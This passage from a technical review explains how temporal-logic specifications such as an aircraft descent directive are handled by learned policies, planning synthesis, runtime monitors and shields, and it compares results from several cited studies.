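Conventional planning software computed two example trajectories for each formula, and 80% of this data went into training. The network learned to imitate the examples by *flow matching*, which gradually turns random numbers into a complete trajectory. Given a formula and the robot's starting state, the trained network generates 1,024 trajectories, and software picks the one with the highest robustness.

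For a car-like robot, the chosen trajectory satisfied 97% of the training formulas but only 45% of new ones from the same four templates. Much of the success also depends on generating many trajectories. In *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested TeLoGraF on 128 unseen formulas for a robot arm. It satisfied 3.9% of them with one trajectory and 53.9% with the best of 256.

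This matters less than it would for a policy that acts step by step, because software can check every trajectory before the aircraft flies it. If none satisfies the formula, the pilot finds out in advance. The result holds only if the aircraft follows the trajectory closely, though, and wind could still push the aircraft into Z.

TeLoGraF is also sensitive to how a formula is written. Meng and Fan repeated parts of formulas, turning "A and B" into the equivalent "A and B and B". Success fell as they added repetitions, but less than with encoders that read the formula as a string of symbols.

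If the formula changes during a run, TeLoGraF can replan from the current state, but its clock restarts at zero, so software would first have to update the time windows. TeLoGraF would need retraining to handle the speed clause, because all of its propositions are about reaching or avoiding regions.

### Tests on drones

The test closest to flight is in *Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The paper adapts a large model that turns camera images and English instructions into actions, so that the model also accepts an STL formula. The instructions specify which places in a warehouse a simulated quadcopter should visit, and the formula restricts its position over time. The model first imitated flights that satisfied their formulas, then learned from pairs of similar flights in which one satisfied the formula and the other broke it.

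| Formulas | Satisfied when the policy ignores the formula | Satisfied by Logic-VLA | English task completed by Logic-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 41.3% | 82.0% | 89.0% |
| Familiar structure, new numbers | 50.0% | 74.8% | 92.2% |
| New structure | 56.8% | 82.0% | 87.5% |

The first column shows that many formulas were easy to satisfy by accident. Logic-VLA's 82% on new structures looks as good as its result on training formulas, but it beat a policy that ignored the formula by 25 percentage points on the new structures, compared with 41 on the training formulas. The new structures also came from only three templates.

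Adding the formula to the English prompt as text worked less well, with 66.5% satisfaction on training formulas and 70.1% on formulas with new numbers. Training directly on robustness came close to Logic-VLA's satisfaction rates but made the drone worse at its task. With a heavy weight on robustness, it satisfied 78.8% of the training formulas but completed only 45% of the tasks given in English.

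Logic-VLA could not accept the descent directive as written. Its encoder has no node for "until", and its propositions cover position but not speed. It carries out 40 actions at ten per second before it reads its inputs again, so a new formula could have no effect for four seconds, during which an aircraft at 140 knots covers almost 300 m. The simulator moved the drone by updating its position directly, so the test gives little evidence of how the policy would handle momentum or wind.

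*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) reports flying a real drone, a small Crazyflie, with software that corrected its actions to satisfy a formula fixed in advance. There appears to be no published test in which a learned policy on a real drone or aircraft received an unfamiliar formula as input, either before or during flight.

Liu and colleagues came closest to testing a mid-run change of formula, using a simulated robot arm whose policy takes a formula in place of an English instruction. The arm received a new formula each time it finished a task, up to five in a row. After completing one task, it completed the next 90 to 92% of the time. An air traffic controller's instruction is harder to handle because it can arrive halfway through a turn, before the aircraft has finished the previous task.

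### Editing the descent directive

Some changes don't require a new formula. If zone Z grows, G¬*z* stays the same, and only the labelling program and the map given to the policy need the new boundary. This works for policies trained with zones in random places, such as DeepLTL's and GenZ-LTL's. *Zero-Shot Signal Temporal Logic Planning with Disjunctive Branch Selection* (2026) warns that planners for unseen STL formulas often assume a fixed map.

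Raising the floor from 3,000 to 3,500 ft is harder. In LTL, "at or above 3,500 ft" is a new proposition, and a policy trained without it hasn't learned what it means. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, compare this to a boss asking an employee to "get the *dax*" when the employee doesn't know what a dax is. Their system learns what propositions mean from labelled examples, but it still needs separate training for each task. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) adds that when a policy works from camera images, there may be no known program to label which propositions are true.

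An engineer could train the policy with altitude floors 500 ft apart, but a longer list of propositions makes learning harder. DeepLTL's success generally fell as the number of regions in one test world rose from 8 to 20. GenZ-LTL avoids a long list by merging its sensor readings into two sets, one for what to reach and one for what to avoid. This requires the policy to sense every proposition in the same way, such as by distance to a zone, so it doesn't suit a mix of places, altitudes and speeds. Giving the policy the altitude as a number, as STL methods can, seems more practical.

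The new floor may also be violated the moment it arrives. If the aircraft is at 3,200 ft, "stay at or above 3,500 ft until B" is already false. With *h′* for "at or above 3,500 ft", a workable version is

(*h* U *b*) ∧ F[0,60](*h′* U *b*).

This keeps the old floor and gives the aircraft a minute to reach the new one, which it must then hold until B.

Now suppose the edit comes 90 seconds after the aircraft passed B, when it is at 2,500 ft. The controller adds a second forbidden zone, and the software loads the whole revised directive as if the flight were just beginning. Two things go wrong:

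- The altitude floor fails immediately, because the new automaton starts in "before B" and the aircraft is below 3,000 ft.
- The speed clause disappears, because it applies only after a moment when *b* is true, and that moment has passed. The aircraft could fly the last 30 seconds of the window at any speed without violating the new formula.

The second error is more dangerous because nothing signals it.

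One remedy is to send only what remains of the directive, as progression does. In this case, that is G¬*z*, the ban on the second zone, and G[0,30](|*V* − 140| ≤ 5). Another remedy is to run the flight's recorded labels through the new automaton, which puts it in the "after B" state with the timer at 90 seconds. But if the aircraft crossed the second zone five minutes ago, when that was still allowed, the replay would put the automaton in the "violated" state.

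When the formula changes in flight, a sensible default is to count visits already completed and apply new prohibitions only from that point on. This won't always be right, because a pilot who adds "photograph P" to a mission may want a new picture even if the aircraft has already been there.

The policy can't be relied on to infer which steps it has completed. Liu and colleagues' robot arm receives a formula that doesn't show this, so it has to infer its progress from the current camera images. It succeeded in 65% of trials on tasks with several stages, such as swapping two bowls by way of an empty plate. A bowl usually stays where the arm put it, but passing B leaves no visible trace.

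## Synthesizing plans and controllers from a formula

A policy trained to follow formulas may still violate the next one it receives. Synthesis instead computes a plan directly from the formula and a model of the aircraft. According to Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, it produces either a strategy that always satisfies the formula in the model or evidence that no such strategy exists. The learned policy then only has to fly the plan from one waypoint to the next or suggest actions for a planner to compare.

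### A counterexample that is a plan

A *model checker* is a program that tests whether every run of a system satisfies a formula. If some run doesn't, the program returns it as a counterexample. Humphrey and colleagues used this to plan missions for uncrewed aircraft, by giving the model checker the negation of what the operator wanted. For the untimed part of the descent directive, that is

¬((*h* U *b*) ∧ G¬*z*).

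A flight satisfies the negated formula if it breaks the altitude floor, never passes B, or enters Z. A counterexample respects the altitude floor, passes B and stays out of Z, so it is a plan. If the model checker instead proves that every flight satisfies the negated formula, the model contains no plan.

The method needs a finite model, so Humphrey and colleagues turned the map into a network of points. An aircraft moves from one point to the next in 60 seconds, and road points are 1.5 km apart. They timed two algorithms on the task in which four aircraft meet at one waypoint. One algorithm stores large sets of states compactly as binary decision diagrams (BDDs). The other converts the search into a problem in true-or-false variables for a satisfiability (SAT) solver. Each separation rule in the table keeps one pair of aircraft apart.

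| Algorithm and grid | Two separation rules | Three rules | Four rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD, 4×4 | 0.10 s | 4.3 s | 10.5 s |
| BDD, 5×5 | 0.55 s | 51 s | 492 s |
| SAT, 4×4 | 0.14 s | 0.09 s | 0.08 s |
| SAT, 5×5 | 0.21 s | 0.24 s | 0.28 s |

These times are from 2014, and today's solvers are much faster, but the results show how much small changes in a formula can affect planning time. On the larger grid, two extra rules made the BDD algorithm almost 900 times slower but barely affected the SAT algorithm. Without any separation rules, the SAT algorithm was slower than the BDD algorithm.

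The SAT algorithm also needs a maximum plan length, which Humphrey and colleagues set to 40 steps in a later test. If the algorithm finds no plan within the limit, a longer one might still exist.

A counterexample can be any flight that satisfies the formula, including a very roundabout one. In tests on a road network, the BDD algorithm's plans were much longer than the SAT algorithm's. An optimizing solver found short plans, but only for fairly short formulas. Humphrey and colleagues say that, in their experience, operators reject poor plans and don't tolerate slow planning tools.

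### Planning as optimization

A *mixed-integer program* minimizes a cost, such as fuel, subject to linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Karaman and Frazzoli's 2008 mission planner used one. Fiaz and Baras (2019), in *A Hybrid Compositional Approach to Optimal Mission Planning for Multi-rotor UAVs*, explain how to translate a formula step by step.

Take the altitude floor. Let *a*ₜ be the altitude at step *t* and *k*ₜ a variable that should be 1 if the aircraft is at or above 3,000 ft and 0 otherwise. With a large number *M*, such as 50,000, and a small one, ε, two constraints are enough:

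*a*ₜ ≥ 3,000 − *M*(1 − *k*ₜ)  and  *a*ₜ ≤ 3,000 − ε + *Mk*ₜ.

If *k*ₜ is 1, the first constraint keeps the aircraft at or above 3,000 ft and the second has no effect. If *k*ₜ is 0, the second keeps it below 3,000 ft and the first has no effect.

Each temporal operator then gets its own variable *K*. For "always" over *n* steps, the constraints are *K* ≤ *k*ₜ at every step and *K* ≥ (sum of all *k*ₜ) − (*n* − 1), so *K* is 1 only if every *k*ₜ is 1. For "eventually", they are *K* ≥ *k*ₜ at every step and *K* ≤ (sum of all *k*ₜ). For "until", each step at which the aircraft might pass B gets a variable that is 1 only if the aircraft passes B at that step and was high at every earlier one. At least one of these variables must be 1. The variable for the whole formula must also equal 1.

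In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the number of conditions and steps. A single condition checked at 30 steps allows about a billion combinations of 0s and 1s, although solvers can usually rule out most of them in large groups.

Fiaz and Baras made the problem smaller by splitting up the mission. Two simulated quadrotors had to fetch objects through a window that only one could pass through at a time. They divided the mission into 13 sub-tasks, each of which took between 2.0 and 11.1 seconds to plan. They cite about 500 seconds for earlier planners, though on other missions. With this approach, someone has to divide the available time between the sub-tasks, and combining the best plan for each one may not give the best plan for the whole mission.

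### Current solvers

Aircraft turn along curves, which linear constraints can only approximate. A more realistic model makes the mixed-integer problem much harder. In *Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants*, Bahari Kordabad, Mamduhi and Soudjani (2026) avoid the 0-or-1 variables by considering one way of satisfying the formula at a time. For the descent directive, that means choosing the second at which the aircraft passes B, as TGPO does, which leaves a list of timed conditions. The planner ranks the possible lists using a rough trajectory, then solves an ordinary optimization problem for each in that order until one works.

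They tested this on simulated wheeled vehicles that had to charge, reach a goal and avoid each other. The mixed-integer solver had 10 attempts at each problem, with a limit of 10,000 seconds.

| Vehicles | Time, ranked lists | Mixed-integer runs that found a plan | Their average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 s | 10 of 10 | 132 s |
| 5 | 65 s | 9 of 10 | 1,301 s |
| 8 | 135 s | 1 of 10 | 5,046 s |

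The ranking is only a guess. In five of ten slightly altered versions of the eight-vehicle problem, the first list had no solution, but the planner found a plan within six attempts.

*Fast and Robust Temporal Logic Planning via ADMM-based Trajectory Optimization* (Pries, Verhagen and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner for smooth curves that alternates between two easier problems, one for the shape of the curve and one for the discrete choices. On five standard tasks, the planner took 0.7 to 7.5 seconds. A mixed-integer solver planning equally smooth curves solved only one of the five within 1,200 seconds. The largest test was a rescue in a mapped cave, where a drone had to find two patients' phones before the patients, go directly to a third patient and return to base. The combined graph of places and mission progress had 28 million states, and planning took 257 seconds. The method is not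 generally guaranteed to find a plan or the best one, and on one task it chose a route with an unnecessary loop.

Pries and colleagues also show that a formula can leave the destination open. In one test, a robot had to visit any one of three regions, each within its own time window. When the planner minimized only the cost of the route, it chose the nearest region. When it maximized the margin in distance, it chose the largest region, and when it maximized the margin in time, it chose the region with the longest window. An operator who cares which region the aircraft visits therefore has to specify it.

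When something changes during a flight, the time needed to replan matters more than the time the first plan took. Smith and Leahy (2026), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, compared two mixed-integer solvers, the commercial Gurobi and the open-source SCIP, with Z3, a logic solver that also handles arithmetic. Of 720 random problems for teams of robots, Gurobi finished 695, Z3 679 and SCIP 471. Smith and Leahy then closed a segment of the planned route, much as a controller might close airspace. In most cases, Z3 produced a new plan in less than half the time the first one took. The robots moved along a graph with fixed travel times, so the planner did not have to account for how they turn.

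Teams are harder to plan for than single aircraft. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) reports that computation grows rapidly with the number of robots for every kind of synthesis. But this growth depends on how much the robots interfere with each other. In *Scalable Multi-Robot Task Allocation and Coordination under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), adding robots hardly slowed the mixed-integer solver when the extra constraints were only loosely connected. *UMBRELLA* (2026), a planner for mixed teams of ground robots and drones, found a first plan in 1.2 seconds for 12 robots and 3.8 seconds for 36. It also reassigned a drone's task when the drone failed mid-mission.

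### A game against the environment

If a controller can close and reopen zone Z at any time, the aircraft needs a strategy that covers whatever the controller might do, rather than a fixed plan. *Reactive synthesis* finds one by treating the problem as a game. At each step the environment makes a move, such as closing Z, and then the system chooses where the aircraft goes. The system wins if the resulting run satisfies the formula. If it can win whatever the environment does, the software outputs the winning strategy as a state machine. Otherwise the formula is *unrealizable*.

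For full LTL, synthesis time can grow double-exponentially with the size of the formula. In *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, Ehlers and Raman (2014) use a restricted part of LTL called generalized reactivity(1), or GR(1), for which the growth is only exponential.

A GR(1) specification has the form "if these assumptions about the environment hold, the system guarantees the following". Both sides can contain starting conditions, rules that apply at every step, and goals that must come true again and again. Suppose an aircraft has to keep flying between its base and B, and every route crosses Z. The guarantees are

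G¬(*z* ∧ *closed*) ∧ GF *b* ∧ GF *base*.

This is unrealizable, because the controller could close Z forever. It becomes realizable if we assume that a closed zone always reopens eventually and that the controller never closes Z while the aircraft is inside. The strategy is then to wait for an opening and cross. If the controller does close Z with the aircraft inside, the second assumption has failed and the guarantees no longer apply.

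The altitude floor isn't in GR(1) form, because GR(1) has no "until". It fits if we replace *b*, which is true only momentarily, with *pastB*, which stays true once *b* has occurred: G(*pastB* ∨ *h*) ∧ GF *pastB*.

### Including the operator in the model

The environment can include the person supervising the aircraft. In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015) modelled a drone that watches a road network while an operator steers its camera. If an image is poor, the drone loiters so that the operator can try again. In their main example, the operator gets a good image 90% of the time under a low workload and 80% under a high one. After ten tasks, fatigue multiplies both figures by 0.7. Under a low workload, this raises the average number of attempts per image from 1.1 to 1.6.

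At some waypoints the operator also chooses the next road, and at the others the software does. Feng and colleagues combined the models of the drone and the operator into a Markov decision process with about 60,000 states, and used it to compute the best routes for three waypoints. The fastest plan took about 400 time units and entered restricted zones 0.75 times on average. Avoiding the zones altogether took at least 1,040 time units. The operator sees these options and picks one, whereas a penalty in a reward would fix the trade-off between flight time and zone entries in advance.

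In a second version, the operator's road choices have no fixed probabilities, so the software plans for the worst case. A worst-case operator could send the drone around a loop forever. Feng and colleagues therefore assumed that the operator sometimes leaves the choice to the software, and the more often that happened, the faster the mission was.

The numbers describing the operator were invented, though they follow general trends in research on human performance. The study shows how a planner could take fatigue into account but not how much fatigue matters on a real mission.

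### Rules on top of a learned policy

In the methods described so far, the planner chooses the route and a learned policy could at most fly it. *Follow The Rules* (Aloor, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022) instead lets a learned policy propose moves and uses STL to choose between them. The setting is Pittsburgh-Butler Regional Airport, which has no control tower. Pilots there are expected to fly a standard rectangular pattern around the runway, but they vary it.

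The researchers trained policies on 111 days of recorded traffic to imitate pilots. Given the last 11 seconds of a flight, a policy predicts the next 20 seconds. Software matches the prediction to one of 30 standard manoeuvres, which combine a speed of 70 or 90 knots with a climb or descent and a turn.

A method called Monte Carlo tree search then looks further ahead. It simulates many sequences of manoeuvres and, at each branch, follows the one with the highest value of

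*Q* + *c*₁*P*√*N* / (1 + *n*) + *c*₂*H*.

*Q* is the average value of the positions that the branch leads to, based on how often real aircraft flew there. *P* is the probability the policy assigns to the manoeuvre. *N* is the number of visits to the current position and *n* the number of visits to this branch, so the middle term favours branches that the search has rarely tried. *H* is the average robustness of the STL formula along the branch, and the constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ are weights. The rules affect only the search, so an engineer can change them without retraining the policy.

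The landing formula is F(Φ₁ ∧ F(Φ₂ ∧ FGΦ₃)), where Φ₁ to Φ₃ place the aircraft in the three legs of the pattern: downwind (parallel to the runway, opposite to the landing direction), base (across the runway's extended centreline) and final approach. The take-off formula only requires the aircraft to reach its goal region eventually. Aloor and colleagues tested 100 random pairs of starting points and goals in a simulator without wind. They counted a flight as successful if it reached the goal, and separately scored how well it satisfied the formula on a scale from 0 to 1.

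| Policy | Success without STL | Success with STL | Rule score without STL | Rule score with STL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Imitation with a goal as input | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Much of the improvement came from take-offs. With the goal-based policy, their success rate rose from 0–0.1, depending on the direction, to 0.8–1.0. Since the take-off formula contains only the goal, this gain shows that the search needed guidance to find its destination, but it provides little evidence about traffic rules. Landings are a better test of those rules, and there the goal-based policy improved from 0.1–0.3 to 0.3–0.8, except from the east, where it did not improve. The plain policy reached only 0.2 on landings from every direction, and from the west it had done better without the formula.

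Aloor and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee that the rules are satisfied. Robustness is only one of three terms in the sum, so a popular manoeuvre can score highest even if it breaks the rules. The software also picks each manoeuvre at random, with probability proportional to how often the search visited it, so it sometimes picks one that the search found inferior. The team had not yet tested the method in a realistic flight simulator or on an aircraft.

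### When no plan satisfies every clause

Sometimes the rules conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example from Singapore, where drivers should leave a metre of space when they pass a parked car and may not cross a double white line. If a car is parked on a narrow road with such a line, a self-driving car may have to break one of these rules to get past.

A formula can also be impossible to satisfy because it was written incorrectly. Fiaz and Baras's printed formula for the first quadrotor's whole mission requires the quadrotor to be at its target from the start, although it begins somewhere else. The error did no harm because the solver received only the formulas for the sub-tasks.

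"No plan exists" is not much help to a pilot who has given several instructions. Ehlers and Raman describe earlier work that finds the cause by removing clauses one at a time. Suppose zone Z grows until it surrounds B:

- Without the speed clause there is still no plan, so the software leaves it out.
- Without the altitude floor there is still no plan, so it leaves that out too.
- Without the ban on Z a plan exists, so it puts the ban back.
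- Without the requirement to pass B a plan exists, so it puts that back as well.

Two clauses remain, and the software can report that the aircraft can't reach B without entering Z. Ehlers and Raman's tool reports on GR(1) specifications, including any unnecessary assumptions, which are often a sign of a badly written guarantee, but it can't detect that an engineer misunderstood the pilot.

The report should also distinguish a proof that no plan exists from a search that ran out of time. In Smith and Leahy's tests, Z3 proved that no plan exists for 541 of the 720 problems and ran out of time on 41. At least 16 of those 41 had a plan, because Gurobi found plans for 16 more problems than Z3 did.

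An aircraft already in the air has to do something even when no plan satisfies every clause. It could violate as few clauses as possible, but that treats a minute at the wrong speed as no better than a minute in Z. A *lexicographic* planner instead ranks the clauses, as a rulebook does, and violates the least important ones first. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies this approach to STL. If the ban on Z ranked first, the aircraft would stay outside it and never pass B.

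A strict ranking can be too rigid, since the planner would abandon the whole mission to avoid one second in the corner of Z. A pilot might prefer to ask the controller for permission to cross, but can do so only if the software reports the conflict before acting on the ranking. Humphrey and colleagues suggest that planners offer operators several plans and use their feedback to revise the specification.

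### Where the guarantee ends

A synthesized plan satisfies the formula in the model, but the real flight can differ from the model. Humphrey and colleagues' network of points represents a zone as the set of points inside it, so the 1.5 km path between two neighbouring points outside Z can still cross a corner of Z. Pries and colleagues avoid this problem by using Bézier curves, each defined by a few control points. A Bézier curve always stays within the smallest convex shape that contains its control points, so if they all lie in a permitted box, the whole curve does too.

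The aircraft must also be able to follow the plan. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a self-driving car that failed to follow its plan even though each component was simple and did what its designers intended. The planner produced a sharp turn next to a concrete barrier. At low speed, the steering controller limited how fast the wheels could turn, so the car drifted off the path towards the barrier. A safety system then braked, which tightened the steering limit further and could leave the car stuck in the middle of an intersection.

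A planner can allow for such errors by leaving a margin. If the plan stays at least 300 m from Z and the aircraft never strays more than 200 m from the plan, the aircraft stays at least 100 m from Z. Errors in timing need a margin too. Suppose the plan is for the aircraft to pass B at 200 seconds and hold 140 knots from 260 to 320 seconds. If the aircraft passes B ten seconds late, the speed clause applies from 270 to 330 seconds, and the aircraft violates it if it follows a planned speed change at 320.

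It is hard to know how far a learned policy can stray from its plan. *Continuous-Time Control Synthesis for Multiple Quadrotors under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) combines mixed-integer planning with a conventional flight controller and tunes the controller's few settings separately. A neural network has thousands of weights or more, so engineers usually measure its tracking error in tests. If the network stays within 200 m of the plan on all 1,000 test flights, they can be 95% confident that it would stray further on fewer than about 0.3% of similar flights. Flights in stronger winds than any in the tests would not count as similar.

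## Monitoring and overriding a policy at run time

A policy that stayed close to its plan on 1,000 test flights can still stray from it in a stronger wind. Two kinds of onboard software can provide a final safeguard: a monitor, which evaluates the specification during the flight and warns someone, and a shield, which replaces the policy's action. Neither needs access to the neural network's internals. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, point out that monitoring works even on a black box, because a monitor examines only the current run, whereas a model checker needs a model that covers every run.

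### Verdicts on an unfinished flight

A temporal-logic formula describes a whole trajectory, but a monitor has only the part flown so far. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts. A formula is satisfied if every possible continuation of the flight would make it true, violated if every one would make it false, and undecided otherwise. The table applies these verdicts to a made-up flight under the descent directive.

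| Moment | Altitude floor | Zone | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 3,600 ft, before B | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Passing B | satisfied | undecided | undecided |
| 95 s after B, first reading of 147 knots | satisfied | undecided | violated |
| 200 s after B, entering Z | satisfied | violated | violated |

A monitor can never confirm the zone clause during the flight, because the aircraft might still enter Z. The altitude floor can also stay undecided if there is no deadline for reaching B. "Settle in the holding pattern for good" can never get a definite verdict, because the aircraft could always leave the pattern or return to it. Some monitors divide "undecided" into "possibly true" and "possibly false", so the pilot at least knows whether the flight so far satisfies the clause.

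Bauer and colleagues' monitor returns a verdict as early as the formula allows, but that can be too late to prevent a violation. The monitor treats every sequence of labels as a possible continuation, including ones that no aircraft could fly, so it still returns "undecided" for an aircraft 100 m from Z and heading straight for it at 140 knots.

A standard-rate turn away from Z takes 30 seconds and carries the aircraft about three-quarters of a mile forward, which it would cover in 19 seconds of straight flight. The turn therefore has to begin at least 19 seconds before the aircraft would reach the boundary. If a pilot needs five seconds to respond, a useful warning has to come at least 24 seconds before. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before a sensor could detect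 that it is falling.

### From a FRET requirement to a monitor on board

NASA has built a chain of tools that turns requirements written in FRET's restricted English into monitors. Dutle, Titolo and colleagues (2020), in *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight*, describe a plan to use it with ICAROUS, NASA's software for uncrewed aircraft that fly beyond the operator's sight. The chain has four steps:

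1. The operator enters a requirement or fills in a template, and FRET translates it into temporal logic.
2. A tool called Ogma translates the formula into the language of Copilot, NASA's monitoring framework.
3. Copilot generates C code that runs in a predictable amount of time and memory.
4. ICAROUS supplies the code with flight data and alerts the operator if the aircraft violates the requirement.

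Ogma uses formulas about the past because a monitor has data only on what has already happened. For the altitude floor, the monitor would check that at every step so far, the aircraft either was high enough or had already passed B. It needs to store only whether the aircraft has passed B and whether it has ever violated the constraint.

Dutle and colleagues give the example of a requirement to stay at least 250 ft horizontally or 50 ft vertically from any other aircraft, but they describe the corresponding ICAROUS setting as 250 ft horizontally *and* 50 ft vertically. Read literally, the "and" would forbid flying 1,000 ft directly above another aircraft, so whoever translates the setting into a formula has to notice the difference.

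The monitor detects violations but does not prevent them. ICAROUS has separate software that predicts conflicts and computes manoeuvres to avoid them. The 2020 design also did not suit directives that arrive by radio, because the operator would have to generate and install new monitors before take-off. Dutle and colleagues suggest installing monitors with adjustable numbers in advance. An operator could then change 3,000 ft to 3,500 ft before a flight, but could not add a kind of clause that nobody had prepared.

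Perez, Mavridou and colleagues later completed the link between FRET and Copilot in *Automated Translation of Natural Language Requirements to Runtime Monitors* and tried it in the flight simulator X-Plane. Their requirement was that if the airspeed falls below 100 metres per second in flight, the aircraft must return to at least 100 within 10 seconds. When they made the aircraft stall, the monitor came on after 10 seconds below the threshold and stayed on after the aircraft recovered.

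Both behaviours follow from the formula. The requirement allows 10 seconds, so it cannot be violated until they have passed. The formula is also true only if the requirement has held at every moment so far, so a single failure makes it permanently false. This suits an engineer reviewing the flight afterwards, but a pilot in a stall needs an alarm that starts earlier and stops when the danger has passed.

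Monitoring also depends on how the labels are defined. The example defines "in flight" as an altitude above zero. If the simulator reports altitude above sea level, an aircraft parked at an airport at an elevation of 800 ft counts as flying too slowly, and the alarm comes on 10 seconds after the monitor starts and stays on.

Users also have to write the code that responds to a violation. The same monitors are useful for testing on the ground. Perez and colleagues attached them to two of the Lockheed Martin problems and fed in random data, which revealed violations within seconds in cases where model checkers had timed out.

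### A monitor that starts a recovery

Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty (2008), in *A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System*, built a monitor at Linköping University in Sweden for uncrewed helicopters. In their main scenario, the helicopters deliver boxes of food and medicine after a disaster. A planner works out the steps, and the monitor checks formulas as the helicopter carries them out. Some formulas apply throughout the mission and others only from the start of a particular step. When the helicopter tries to pick up a box, for example, the formula

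F[0,5] G[0,1] *attached*

requires that within five seconds the box begins a full second attached to the magnet. A magnet that grips for an instant and drops the box doesn't satisfy it.

Like LTL2Action, the monitor uses progression to rewrite the formula after every sample. The flight software can therefore send the monitor a new formula whenever a new step begins. Handling a directive that arrives in flight would also require the ability to accept a new formula.

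Kvarnström and colleagues show how a formula can allow for sensor noise. If the formula requires the speed to be at most the limit at all times, a single high reading raises an alarm. G F[0,1](speed ≤ limit) tolerates high readings for up to a second, but one reading within the limit each second is enough to satisfy it. A stricter version requires a full second of readings within the limit, starting no more than a second after any high reading. Each allowance prevents some false alarms but delays some true ones.

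Monitoring took little computing power even in 2008. At ten samples a second, 5% of the helicopter's 1.4 GHz processor could handle 125 copies of the simpler noise-tolerant formula or 75 of the stricter one, even in the worst case. Collecting and processing the sensor data was more likely to be the bottleneck.

When a formula fails, the system runs a recovery procedure linked to that formula, updates its assumptions and makes a new plan. For example, if a helicopter can't take off with a loaded carrier, the system lowers its estimate of how many boxes the helicopter can lift. The team tested the system in real flights and in simulations that included the flight hardware. The box deliveries took place only in simulation because the winch and magnet weren't ready.

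The aircraft has time to replan after dropping a box, but not after entering Z or sinking below the floor, so something has to intervene before it violates those clauses.

### Shields and the safe set

A shield needs a model of what the aircraft can do next. Alshiekh and colleagues combine the automaton for the specification with a coarse model of the environment and treat the result as a game, as in reactive synthesis. The software then computes the *safe set*, the states from which the aircraft can always avoid a violation. It starts with every state that doesn't already violate the specification, then repeatedly removes states in which no action is certain to keep the aircraft in the set, until no such states remain. During the flight, the shield allows only actions that keep the aircraft in the safe set whatever the environment does.

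Suppose the aircraft is descending at 1,000 ft per minute and loses another 50 ft while it levels off. At 3,030 ft and two miles before B, it is above the 3,000 ft floor but outside the safe set, because it will sink to 2,980 ft even if it starts to level off immediately. A shield would have made it start to level off by 3,050 ft. One second before B, 3,030 ft is safe, because the aircraft will pass B, where the floor ends, before it sinks to 3,000 ft.

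A shield can either give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from or check the policy's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. The second arrangement suits a policy that somebody else has already trained. In the basic version, the replacement is an arbitrary safe action, so the shield might order a steep left turn where a slight right turn would do. If the policy ranks its actions, the shield can use the highest-ranked safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could make that action lead to a violation.

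One limit of this approach is that a shield of this kind enforces only safety properties. It can keep the aircraft high before B, but it can't make the aircraft go to B. If the policy keeps commanding an early descent, the aircraft might circle under the shield's control until it runs out of fuel.

The guarantee also depends on the model, so it no longer applies if the model allows for winds up to 30 knots and the wind reaches 40. The game counts any state that contradicts the model as a win for the shield. In the simplified version of the construction, the shield then allows every action for the rest of the run. An engineer would instead want it to sound an alarm and hand over control to something else.

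Planning for the worst case can also rule out too many actions, since in gusty air every action may carry some small risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) describes a shield that blocks actions whose estimated risk is too high but never blocks the safest one, so the policy always has an action available. The paper also notes that the probability of a violation over unlimited time is often 1, so a useful risk limit must apply to a finite period.

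The probabilities usually come from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates a range for each one and assumes the worst value in that range. Its shield tracks a *violation budget*, the probability of a violation that is still allowed. Suppose the budget is 1%. An action that has a 10% chance of leading to a state with an unavoidable 5% risk of violation, and is otherwise safe, uses half the budget. The guarantee holds with a stated confidence, because the true probabilities could lie outside the estimated ranges. In the paper's experiments, a shield that used single estimates instead of ranges could violate the safety limit.

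These shields mostly choose between separate actions in a finite model, while an aircraft's controls move continuously. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests on the VISTA F-16 of a continuous version, which enforced limits on g-force, altitude and position while a human pilot flew. The software passed safe commands through unchanged and altered unsafe ones as little as possible. These limits resemble "always" clauses. An altitude floor that ends at B would also need an automaton to switch it off. The tests don't show how the system would work with a learned policy that pushes against a limit for minutes at a time.

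### Predictions with a known error rate

Instead of a full model, a monitor or shield can use a prediction of the next few seconds, provided it knows how wrong the prediction might be. *Conformal prediction* estimates this from past errors. An engineer takes *k* flights that the predictor wasn't trained on, called calibration flights, and records the prediction error on each. The engineer also chooses a *miscoverage* δ, the acceptable chance that the bound will be too small. If *C* is the error in position ⌈(*k* + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ when the errors are sorted from smallest to largest, then the error *R* on the next flight satisfies

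*P*(*R* ≤ *C*) ≥ 1 − δ.

With 99 calibration flights and δ = 0.05, *C* is the 95th smallest error. If *C* is 3 knots, the next prediction will be within 3 knots of the true value with probability at least 95%. The predictor can be a neural network of any quality, but a bad one will have a large *C*.

The statement assumes that the next flight is drawn independently from the same distribution as the calibration flights, although exchangeability, a slightly weaker condition, is enough. The 95% figure is an average over all flights. If one flight in ten is gusty, the bound could hold on every calm flight but only half of the gusty ones and still hold on 95% of flights overall.

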